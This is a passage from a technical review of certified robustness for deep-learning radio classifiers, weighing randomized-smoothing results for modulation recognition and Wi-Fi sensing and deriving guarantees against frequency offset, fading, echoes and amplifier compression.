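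It is also uncertain whether filtered smoothing outperforms ordinary smoothing. Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion of the curves that ordinary smoothing consistently did best and that filtered smoothing beat adversarial training, but in their conclusion they claim that filtered smoothing beat both.

#### An attacker below the cut-off

An attacker who knows about the filter can put all the perturbation's energy at low frequencies, which the filter passes almost unchanged. This recovers most of the 2.4 dB that the ordinary attacks lost. The attacker may gain more than that by computing the gradient through the filter and searching for the most harmful low-frequency waveform, instead of relying on whatever part of a broadband attack gets through.

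Zhang and colleagues report no attack of this kind, so the accuracy gains may not hold against an attacker who adapts. The certificate covers such an attacker, but only up to a norm of 0.0032. It also does not account for how the filter weakens high-frequency perturbations. At twice the cut-off frequency, the filter's gain is 1/√17, or about 0.24, so a perturbation there needs about four times the amplitude to offset the filter.

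A filter also has to suit the signal. For single-sideband AM, the filter removed 9.8 dB of the signal but only 3.0 dB of the perturbation, so the signal-to-perturbation ratio fell from 15.7 to 8.9 dB. About 90% of the signal energy in these windows must have been at frequencies that the filter weakens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a filter symmetric about zero frequency may suit a one-sided signal badly, but symmetry alone cannot explain the loss, because a one-sided signal below the cut-off would pass intact.

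This is a problem for a modulation classifier because its filter must be set before the signal type is known. Tuning errors cause a related problem. The 36 kHz satellite Doppler shift discussed earlier would move the spectrum by 4.6 places, enough to push energy from index 15 to the filter's edge.

### Wi-Fi sensing

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested five network designs that recognize activities or identify people from channel state information (CSI), the receiver's estimate of the channel's gain on each subcarrier. Each input contains up to 85,500 numbers, which are the amplitudes of these gains over 250 time steps. Two of the four datasets come from a laboratory, and the other two come from CSI-Bench, which was recorded in homes and offices with commercial devices.

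They add their perturbations to the extracted CSI, not to a radio signal. They explain that automatic gain control and synchronization have no usable gradient, which rules out the usual way of computing the worst transmitted attack. They call the digital attack a strict upper limit on what a transmitted attack could do. A transmitted signal can affect the network only by changing its input, so an attacker who can make any change of a given size is at least as powerful as one who must produce that change by radio.

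That argument applies to the most harmful change of a given size, which an optimizer may not find. It also compares sizes at the network's input, where the receiver's processing could turn a weak transmitted signal into a large change.

Some of their attacks therefore obey physical constraints. The program spreads the perturbation over neighbouring subcarriers to match plausible echo delays, smooths it over time to match a limited Doppler shift, and correlates it across the antennas. It also penalizes perturbed data that differ statistically from the clean data. These constraints cut the success rate of attacks on activity recognition, averaged over models and attack strengths, from 53.5% to 27.1% in the laboratory data and from 75.4% to 19.3% in CSI-Bench. The constrained attacks also took longer to compute. For one recurrent network, the time per input rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds,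 while the success rate fell from 98.4% to 30.3%.

For identifying people in CSI-Bench, however, the constrained attack succeeded more often than the unconstrained one (5.4% compared with 2.2%). The unconstrained attack could have used any of the constrained perturbations at the same strength, so its search must have missed harmful ones, and its success rate is not an upper limit in practice. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe their constraints as a stand-in for real propagation and have not tested them against transmitted attacks.

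They then compared smoothing with adversarial training under an attack 10 dB below the signal. The figures are averages over the five network designs.

| | Activities, laboratory | People, laboratory | Activities, CSI-Bench | People, CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no attack | 95.2% | 95.8% | 84.4% | 97.6% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 36.3% | 99.9% | 9.0% | 98.5% |
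| Smoothing, no attack | 93.7% | 96.5% | 77.8% | 99.6% |
| Smoothing, under attack | 28.6% | 97.8% | 22.5% | 99.8% |
| Smoothing, certified accuracy | 82.1% | 82.5% | 39.1% | 86.1% |
| Smoothing, mean certified radius | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that smoothing provides the strongest overall protection, but the evidence for activity recognition is mixed. Under attack, smoothing did worse than adversarial training in the laboratory data and better in CSI-Bench, where it also reduced accuracy on clean inputs more. The differences between network designs are much larger than those between defences. In the laboratory data, accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of about 40 points across the five designs with each defence.

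Results for identifying people were near-perfect, but they are easy to misread. With adversarial training, accuracy on the laboratory data was higher under attack than without one, probably because an attack succeeded only if it made the network misidentify someone as a particular other person. Any other outcome counted as a success for the defence. Attacks on activity recognition only had to cause some error, and this difference in difficulty may explain much of why people seem easier to protect than activities.

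For laboratory activities, certified accuracy was 82.1%, but accuracy under attack was only 28.6%. If both figures describe the same smoothed classifier, the attack must have been far larger than the certified radii. The training description sets the noise at a "20 dB operating point", which presumably means noise 20 dB weaker than the signal. For an input of 85,500 numbers, the σ of that noise would be only 0.034% of the input's norm. Even if all 10,000 votes agreed, the largest certified radius would be about 59 dB below the signal, while the attack was only 10 dB below it. For the smaller CSI-Bench inputs, the largest radius would be about 51 dB below the signal.

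The mean radius is almost the same for three of the four datasets and hardly varies between network designs. As in the audio experiments of Park and colleagues, this suggests that most inputs reached the limit set by σ and the number of votes, in which case the mean gives little information about the networks. A radius of 0.59 is also difficult to convert into a signal strength. The preprocessing centres each subcarrier's amplitudes on zero, but the smoothing formula replaces negative values with zero, which makes sense only for amplitudes that have not been centred. The units of the radius are therefore unclear.

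Certified accuracy for activities on CSI-Bench, which covers 16 types of device, was less than half the laboratory figure. The varied hardware and rooms may have contributed, but the two datasets also differ in their activities, input size and number of antennas. In both cases, training and test data came from the same collection, so the experiment measures certified accuracy on varied real channels but not on new ones.

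### Other radio tasks and the missing tests

No certified accuracy appears to have been published for RF fingerprinting or beam selection. *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (2026) defends against an attacker who alters the signal strengths a base station uses to choose a beam. Its defence is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, which does not by itself provide a certified radius.

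Defences described as "certified" in this literature may not have a proven guarantee. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025) calls three competing defences certified but says they offer only empirical robustness. Its own method checks a network's answer with a classical statistical test that has a robustness theorem. In simulations of estimating a signal's direction, the test stayed accurate under attacks that defeated the other defences.

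Smoothing is also used in semantic communication, in which neural networks encode and decode the content of a message. *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (2026) averages a transmitter's output over Gaussian noise and proves a limit on how quickly the average can change. This is meant to weaken backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training, so the result is not a certified accuracy for a radio classifier.

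Other work replaces the vote with formal verification, which computes limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a given range. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) applies it to semantic communication. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies it to a neural receiver that reconstructs images, using models of Gaussian noise and Rayleigh fading. This second paper comes closest to testing a certificate over a real radio link. The largest image error observed over the air was 0.082, within the certified limit of 0.128. The test could have disproved the limit, but it cannot confirm it for other channels. The certificate also covers only image error, so it does not show whether a classifier's label would change.

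None of the three smoothing studies tested a certified classifier under a deliberately added Doppler shift, a fading channel absent from its training data, or amplifier compression. RML2016.10a contains slight frequency drift and mild fading, and the Wi-Fi recordings contain real echoes and hardware faults, but the classifiers were trained on data with the same conditions.

*Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026), a survey, argues that the assumptions behind smoothing rarely hold across a whole wireless system. It proposes stating certificates as ranges of SNR or as limits on error vector magnitude, a signal's deviation from its ideal points relative to the signal's size. The largest possible radius in the filtering study, 0.0032, is 3.8% of a window's norm. At one million samples a second, a frequency offset of about 80 Hz moves a window that far, and the car in the earlier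 example causes three times as much. The 3.9% amplifier distortion computed earlier for one waveform at a back-off of 8 dB would also exceed that radius.

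## Guarantees against frequency shift, fading and distortion

An additive certificate is poorly suited to a frequency offset because it must cover movement in any of 256 dimensions, while an offset moves the window along a single curve. A proof can use this by randomizing the offset instead of the samples. Most of the guarantees below are calculations for radio, based on theorems that researchers have tested on images. The exception is a network designed to ignore certain frequency shifts, which its developers tested on synthetic radio signals.

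### Smoothing over the frequency offset

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extends randomized smoothing to any transformation whose parameters add, meaning that applying it with parameter a and then with b gives the same result as applying it once with a + b. The classifier transforms many copies of its input, each by a random amount drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and takes a majority vote. If the winning label has a share of at least p_A, it also wins after any further transformation whose parameter is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This radius has the same formula as for added noise, but it is measured in the units of the parameter.

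Frequency shifts meet the condition, because the factors that they apply to sample n combine:

e^{j2πan} · e^{j2πbn} = e^{j2π(a+b)n}

Suppose a receiver uses σ = 0.002 cycles per sample and 99% of the copies get the same label. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the certified range is about 0.0047 cycles per sample in either direction, or 4.7 kHz at one million samples a second. About 690 unanimous votes are enough to establish the 99% figure at α = 0.001.

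This range is almost 20 times the car's Doppler shift of 240 Hz. It also includes the offset of 0.003 cycles per sample at which Han and colleagues' classifier lost about 17 points. The additive certificate with a radius of 0.0123 covered only about 26 Hz. The satellite's shift of 36 kHz is nearly eight times this range, and covering it at the same p_A would require random offsets with a standard deviation of 15.5 kHz. However, the original σ is enough if the receiver has already corrected the satellite's shift to within 4.7 kHz.

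The certified range is wide because the randomness affects only one number. A typical random offset here is less than half the certified range, whereas additive noise in 256 dimensions, at the same p_A, is typically about seven times the radius it certifies.

A frequency shift multiplies each radio sample without moving it, so smoothing also avoids the interpolation that makes the method slow for images. After rotating an image, a program has to interpolate between pixels, so two turns of 15 degrees differ slightly from one turn of 30. Fischer and colleagues bound this error and add a second layer of smoothing, with ordinary noise, to tolerate it. Without the second layer, smoothing gave no proof but raised accuracy on small photographs from 26% to 85% under the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees, taking about a second per image. With the proof, certified accuracy at 30 degrees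 was 25% and each image took almost six minutes.

Software applies a frequency shift F_ν to a window that already contains both signal x and noise n, which gives F_ν(x + n), but Doppler acts before the receiver's noise is added, which gives F_νx + n. A certificate for one received window therefore does not prove what the label would have been with a different Doppler shift and exactly the same noise. But if the noise is white and Gaussian, rotating its samples does not change its statistics, so both orders produce the same windows equally often. Over many windows, accuracy under a real shift should then be at least the share of windows that the receiver labels correctly and certifies beyond that shift.

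Filtering matters more because if Doppler pushes part of a signal past the edge of the receiver's filter, the filter removes that part, and a later shift in software cannot restore it. The filter must therefore be flat over the signal's whole band at every frequency offset the guarantee covers.

### Gain and phase

Flat fading multiplies the window by one complex number, which has a phase and a gain. If the receiver rotates each copy by an angle chosen uniformly from the full circle, the fading phase doesn't affect the distribution of copies, so the vote shares are the same for every phase.

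Successive gains multiply, so their logarithms add. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses this property for changes of image contrast, which multiply every pixel by e^k. For radio signals, smoothing with random gains that have a standard deviation of 3 dB would certify gain changes of up to 7 dB in either direction at p_A = 0.99.

Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, draw the multiplier from a Rayleigh distribution with a median of 1. At p_A = 0.99, this certifies factors from 0.12 to 2.58. Applied to a signal's amplitude, this would cover gains from −18 dB to +8 dB, which suits fading because it can weaken a signal by more decibels than it strengthens it. If the receiver also randomizes the phase, each randomized copy is the received window after another simulated Rayleigh fade.

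Their experiments used gamma correction, which raises the brightness of each pixel to a power. Certified accuracy fell significantly once they accounted for rounding each colour to 8 bits, because rounding between two transformations stops them from combining exactly. A radio receiver's analogue-to-digital converter causes the same problem, though the error is smaller with more bits.

Noise is a more serious obstacle to guarantees against gain changes than to guarantees against frequency shifts. Scaling a received window also scales its noise, whereas a fade in the air weakens only the signal. The certificate therefore covers gain changes after the noise has entered, but not a fade that lowers the SNR from 10 to −4 dB. A receiver that scales every window to unit energy already ignores the gain changes that the certificate covers.

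A receiver that can measure the channel gain could divide the signal by it and then add noise until every window is as noisy as in the deepest fade it is designed to cover. The classifier's input would then have the same statistics in all shallower fades, so the classifier would be equally accurate in all of them. But it would be no more accurate in a good channel than in the deepest fade.

### Echoes

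Unlike gains, two echoes applied in succession do not combine into a single echo. An echo of relative strength a and a delay of d samples adds a·x[n−d] to the signal. If a second channel adds an echo of strength b with the same delay, the result has an echo of strength a + b at delay d and another of strength ab at delay 2d. Fischer's theorem therefore does not apply. *GSmooth* (2022) describes the same limitation for images, where the methods of Fischer and colleagues and of Li and colleagues work only for simple transformations with convenient mathematical properties.

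Some channels allow no guarantee. If an echo is as strong as the direct wave, the two cancel completely at certain frequencies. The receiver then records identical windows for two signals that differ only at those frequencies, so the classifier must give them the same label. If it gave them different labels without the echo, the echo changes at least one of them.

A proof is sometimes possible even when a distortion destroys information. Gaussian blur removes detail from an image, but Li and colleagues show that two blurs in succession are equivalent to a single blur whose squared width is the sum of theirs. They draw the random amount of blur from an exponential distribution because it cannot be negative. For blur with a squared width of up to 16, they certified correct labels for 63.6% of small photographs, while an ordinary network kept 3.4% accuracy under attack. A radio filter with a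 Gaussian frequency response would behave in the same way, but multipath does not.

For transformations that do not combine as simply, Li and colleagues choose a grid of many parameter values, transform the input with each, and compute an additive certificate for every transformed version. If every other possible version lies within the certified radius of one on the grid, the guarantee covers the whole parameter range.

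This soon becomes impractical for echoes. Changing an echo's complex strength by 0.01 moves the window by about 1% of its norm. With an additive radius of 0.0123, it takes about 2,000 grid points to cover echoes with one known delay, any phase and up to half the direct wave's amplitude. At 10,000 votes each, that is about 20 million classifications for one window. A second independent echo would square the number of grid points. The calculation also starts from the window without echoes, which is available in experiments but not to a receiver in the field. If an echo makes the network mistake QPSK for 16-QAM, at least one grid point will get a different label and there will be no certificate.

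### Amplifier compression

The Rapp model of an amplifier, introduced earlier, has a convenient property. Raising its output amplitude g(A) to the power −2p gives

g(A)^{−2p} = A^{−2p} + A_sat^{−2p}

An amplifier therefore adds a constant, s = A_sat^{−2p}, to A^{−2p}. Two amplifiers in a row with the same smoothness p act as one whose s is the sum of theirs. A perfect amplifier has s = 0, and stronger compression means a larger s. Like blur, compression can only increase, so the exponential certificate of Li and colleagues applies. With random values of s averaging m, it covers any s up to

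m ln(1/(2(1 − p_A)))

which is 3.9m at p_A = 0.99. In the earlier 16-QAM example, the outermost points sit exactly at the saturation amplitude. If their amplitude is 1, then s = 1, and m = 0.26 is enough to cover it. With p = 2, an amplifier with this average s saturates at 1.4 times the outermost amplitude, so the random compression is fairly mild.

This calculation has not been tested as a defence, and it assumes that p is known and that the amplifier does not distort the phase. It suits the receiver's amplifier better than the transmitter's, because software can apply further compression directly to the receiver amplifier's output if there is no filter in between. Noise and echoes alter the transmitter amplifier's output before it reaches the software.

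The range of 3.9m also applies only when the vote starts from the uncompressed window. A receiver has only the compressed window, and can only make copies that are at least as compressed. If the vote started from the uncompressed window, a share 1 − e^{−s/m} of the copies would be less compressed than any the receiver can test, and in the worst case all of these would get a different label. The receiver can therefore certify that compression has not changed the label only if p_A e^{−s/m} exceeds one half. At p_A = 0.99 this limits s to 0.68m, less than a fifth of the range an experimenter can certify from clean signals.

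Hard clipping is worse, because every amplitude above the limit comes out at the limit. Clipping twice has the same effect as clipping once at the lower limit, so the parameters do not add, and many different first limits give the same result. The theorem of Li and colleagues does not cover such cases. The remaining option is to bound how far clipping moved the window, which requires a known maximum amplitude. If ten of 128 samples are at the limit, and the receiver knows that none exceeded it by more than 10% of the signal's root-mean-square amplitude, then clipping moved the window by at most √10 × 0.1/√128, or 2.8% of its norm. This is more than twice the additive radius of 0.0123.

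### A network that ignores whole-bin shifts

Bagchi and Hutchenson build the guarantee into the network's design. The network first computes the signal's spectrum, where a frequency shift of a whole number of bins moves every value by that number of places, and values that leave one end reappear at the other. Convolutional layers apply the same filter at every position, so their output moves too. Finally, the network averages over all positions, which removes the effect of the shift.

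An ordinary network's weak point is the step that shortens the data between layers. If a layer keeps every second value, a shift by one place makes it keep the other half. Bagchi and Hutchenson instead split the values into the two interleaved halves, compute the norm of each, and keep the half with the larger norm. After a shift, the two halves swap places, but the layer still keeps the same one. The proof holds when the input length of each such layer is divisible by its stride, the number of interleaved sets. With 128 bins and a stride of 2, the lengths are 128, 64 and 32, all divisible by 2.

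The network was trained on synthetic windows of 128 samples, none of them Doppler-shifted. Shifting the test signals by 20 bins left every accuracy unchanged to the two decimal places given. The proof assumes that the convolutions wrap around the ends of the spectrum. The paper gives the amount of padding in these layers but not whether it wraps.

Real shifts rarely equal a whole number of bins. The car's shift is only 0.03 of a bin, so the theorem does not cover it. To make the bins finer, Bagchi and Hutchenson pad each window with zeros. They then compared the padded network with an ordinary one under random shifts of 1 to 5,000 Hz:

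| Signal type | Ordinary, no shift | Ordinary, shifted | Invariant, no shift | Invariant, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chirp | 95% | 4% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| Hopping tone | 90% | 90% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Tone | 96% | 60% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Noise | 96% | 97% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| BPSK | 89% | 5% | 57.7% | 58.5% |
| QPSK | 38% | 24% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| 8PSK | 43% | 50% | 26.5% | 25.4% |
| Average of the seven | 78% | 47% | 67% | 67% |

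The invariant network's accuracy is stable under the shift, but it is low for modulation classification. On the three PSK types it averages 31% with or without the shift. The ordinary network averages 57% without the shift and 26% with it, so most of the invariant network's advantage comes from chirps and tones. Bagchi and Hutchenson attribute the loss of accuracy to training on spectra. A likely reason is that BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK have almost the same power spectrum and differ mainly in the phase relations between bins.

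No proof covers the padded results either. With 280 zeros on each side and a stride of 4, the three shortening layers receive 688, 172 and 43 values, and 43 is not divisible by 4. Bagchi and Hutchenson chose this combination because it had the smallest change in accuracy of the 124 they tried, so the change might well be larger on new data. They don't state the sampling rate, so readers cannot convert the 5,000 Hz to bins.

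In principle, smoothing can cover offsets that fall between whole bins. Any offset is a whole number of bins plus a remainder of at most half a bin, which is 0.0039 cycles per sample for a window of 128. The certified range of 0.0047 worked out above is larger than that. If a receiver used σ = 0.002 to smooth a network that was exactly invariant to whole-bin shifts, a 99% vote would therefore certify the label for every possible offset.

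This invariance does not stop an additive attack. If a perturbation changes the network's label at one offset, it also changes the label when the signal and perturbation shift together, so the attacker does not need to know the receiver's oscillator error. Bagchi and Hutchenson did not test any attacks. To defend against them, a receiver could add Gaussian noise to the samples and take a vote as before. Since shifting white noise does not change its statistics, the smoothed classifier would still be invariant to whole-bin shifts, and its certified radius would hold at all of them. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) studies how to combine invariance with smoothing.

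### An offset and an attack together

A classifier with one certificate for frequency offsets and another for additive perturbations may still fail when both occur at once. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that such separate guarantees do not combine in general. Their theorem gives a joint guarantee for inputs with a discrete part, such as text, and a continuous part, such as an image, provided the noise on the two parts is independent.

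A frequency offset is continuous, so a simpler argument works. Suppose each copy gets both a random offset with standard deviation σ_ν and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every number. Rotating the noise does not change its statistics, so it makes no difference which comes first. The offset then behaves like a 257th coordinate with its own noise level. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, prove a certificate for noise that differs between coordinates, and Fischer and colleagues have a similar result for several parameters. Applied here, both give the condition

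(ν/σ_ν)² + (‖δ‖₂/σ)² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)²

where ν is the change in offset and δ the perturbation as received. With σ_ν = 0.002, σ = 0.01, p_A = 0.99 and windows of unit energy at one million samples a second, the guarantee covers the following:

| Frequency offset | Largest perturbation norm | Strength relative to the window |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0233 | 32.7 dB below |
| 240 Hz | 0.0232 | 32.7 dB below |
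| 2,400 Hz | 0.0199 | 34.0 dB below |
| 4,000 Hz | 0.0119 | 38.5 dB below |
| 4,700 Hz | none | none |

The car's Doppler shift barely reduces the guarantee. An offset of 4,000 Hz and a perturbation of norm 0.02 would each be within the guarantee alone, but together they could reduce the original label's share of the vote from 99% to 31%, which is why the joint condition is necessary. The attacker's own Doppler shift needs no extra allowance, because it rotates the perturbation without changing its norm.

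A joint guarantee makes a high p_A harder to reach, because 99% of the copies now have to agree despite two kinds of randomness. None of these papers reports a radio measurement of that share. Li and colleagues measured joint guarantees on small photographs, using a grid. They certified 61.4% of the images for rotations of up to 30 degrees and brightness changes of up to 20%, and 55.2% when they also allowed additive perturbations with a norm of up to 0.05.

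Hong and colleagues developed unequal noise for images, adding more of it to the less important parts. They report improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. In radio, this suggests adding more noise outside the signal's band than inside it, which would certify larger perturbations outside the band. But an attacker can transmit inside the band, and Hong and colleagues show that the radius certified in all directions depends on the smallest noise level. A frequency shift would also change noise whose level varies with frequency, so the joint condition above would no longer hold.

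The theorem of Delattre and colleagues could be useful for impairments that come in steps, such as a timing error of a whole number of samples. If samples that leave one end of the window reappear at the other, the error only reorders them and white noise stays white. A real delay brings in new samples at the edge, which would need separate treatment. An echo breaks the assumption of independent noise because it makes neighbouring noise samples depend on each other. Delattre and colleagues tested their method on a safety filter for images with text and on tabular data.

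### One window or average accuracy

The guarantees so far apply to individual windows. A network operator may care more about how far average accuracy can fall when a whole set of conditions changes, for example when a system that worked for pedestrians moves to a motorway. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a bound of this kind. The classifier transforms each input once, at random, and labels the result without a vote. For Gaussian randomness with standard deviation σ, accuracy changes by at most

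erf(ε/(2√2σ))

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1, and ε is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new conditions. This distance is the average change needed to turn each old input into its paired new input, using the pairing that makes the average smallest.

When σ is 0.002 cycles per sample, an average frequency offset of 240 Hz can lower accuracy by at most 4.8 points. The limit rises to 45 points at an average of 2,400 Hz and to almost 100 at 36 kHz, so the bound is useful only for small offsets. A certificate for a single window is much stronger at 2,400 Hz if 99% of the window's copies agree, because the offset then cannot change the label. The accuracy bound is weaker because it must hold however the copies' votes divide.

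In return, it allows a few windows to have very large offsets if the average stays small. It also takes only one classification per window in operation, where a vote takes hundreds or thousands. The order of Doppler and noise causes no difficulty here either, because the theorem concerns only distributions, and with white noise, real shifts and shifts in software produce the same distribution of windows. The same theorem covers additive attacks with a limited average norm, including those that use more power on some windows than on others.

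Kumar and colleagues tested the bound on changes in the colour and brightness of images, so the radio figures are again calculations rather than measurements. To use them, an operator would need to know the average offset in the new conditions, which the theorem does not give. The bound also assumes that only the offset changes. If the new site has different echoes, no frequency shift can turn the old windows into the new ones, and the distance is infinite. Measuring the distance between the samples directly makes it finite, but an echo with half the direct wave's amplitude moves a window by about half its norm. With additive noise of σ = 0.01, the limit on the loss is then 100 points.
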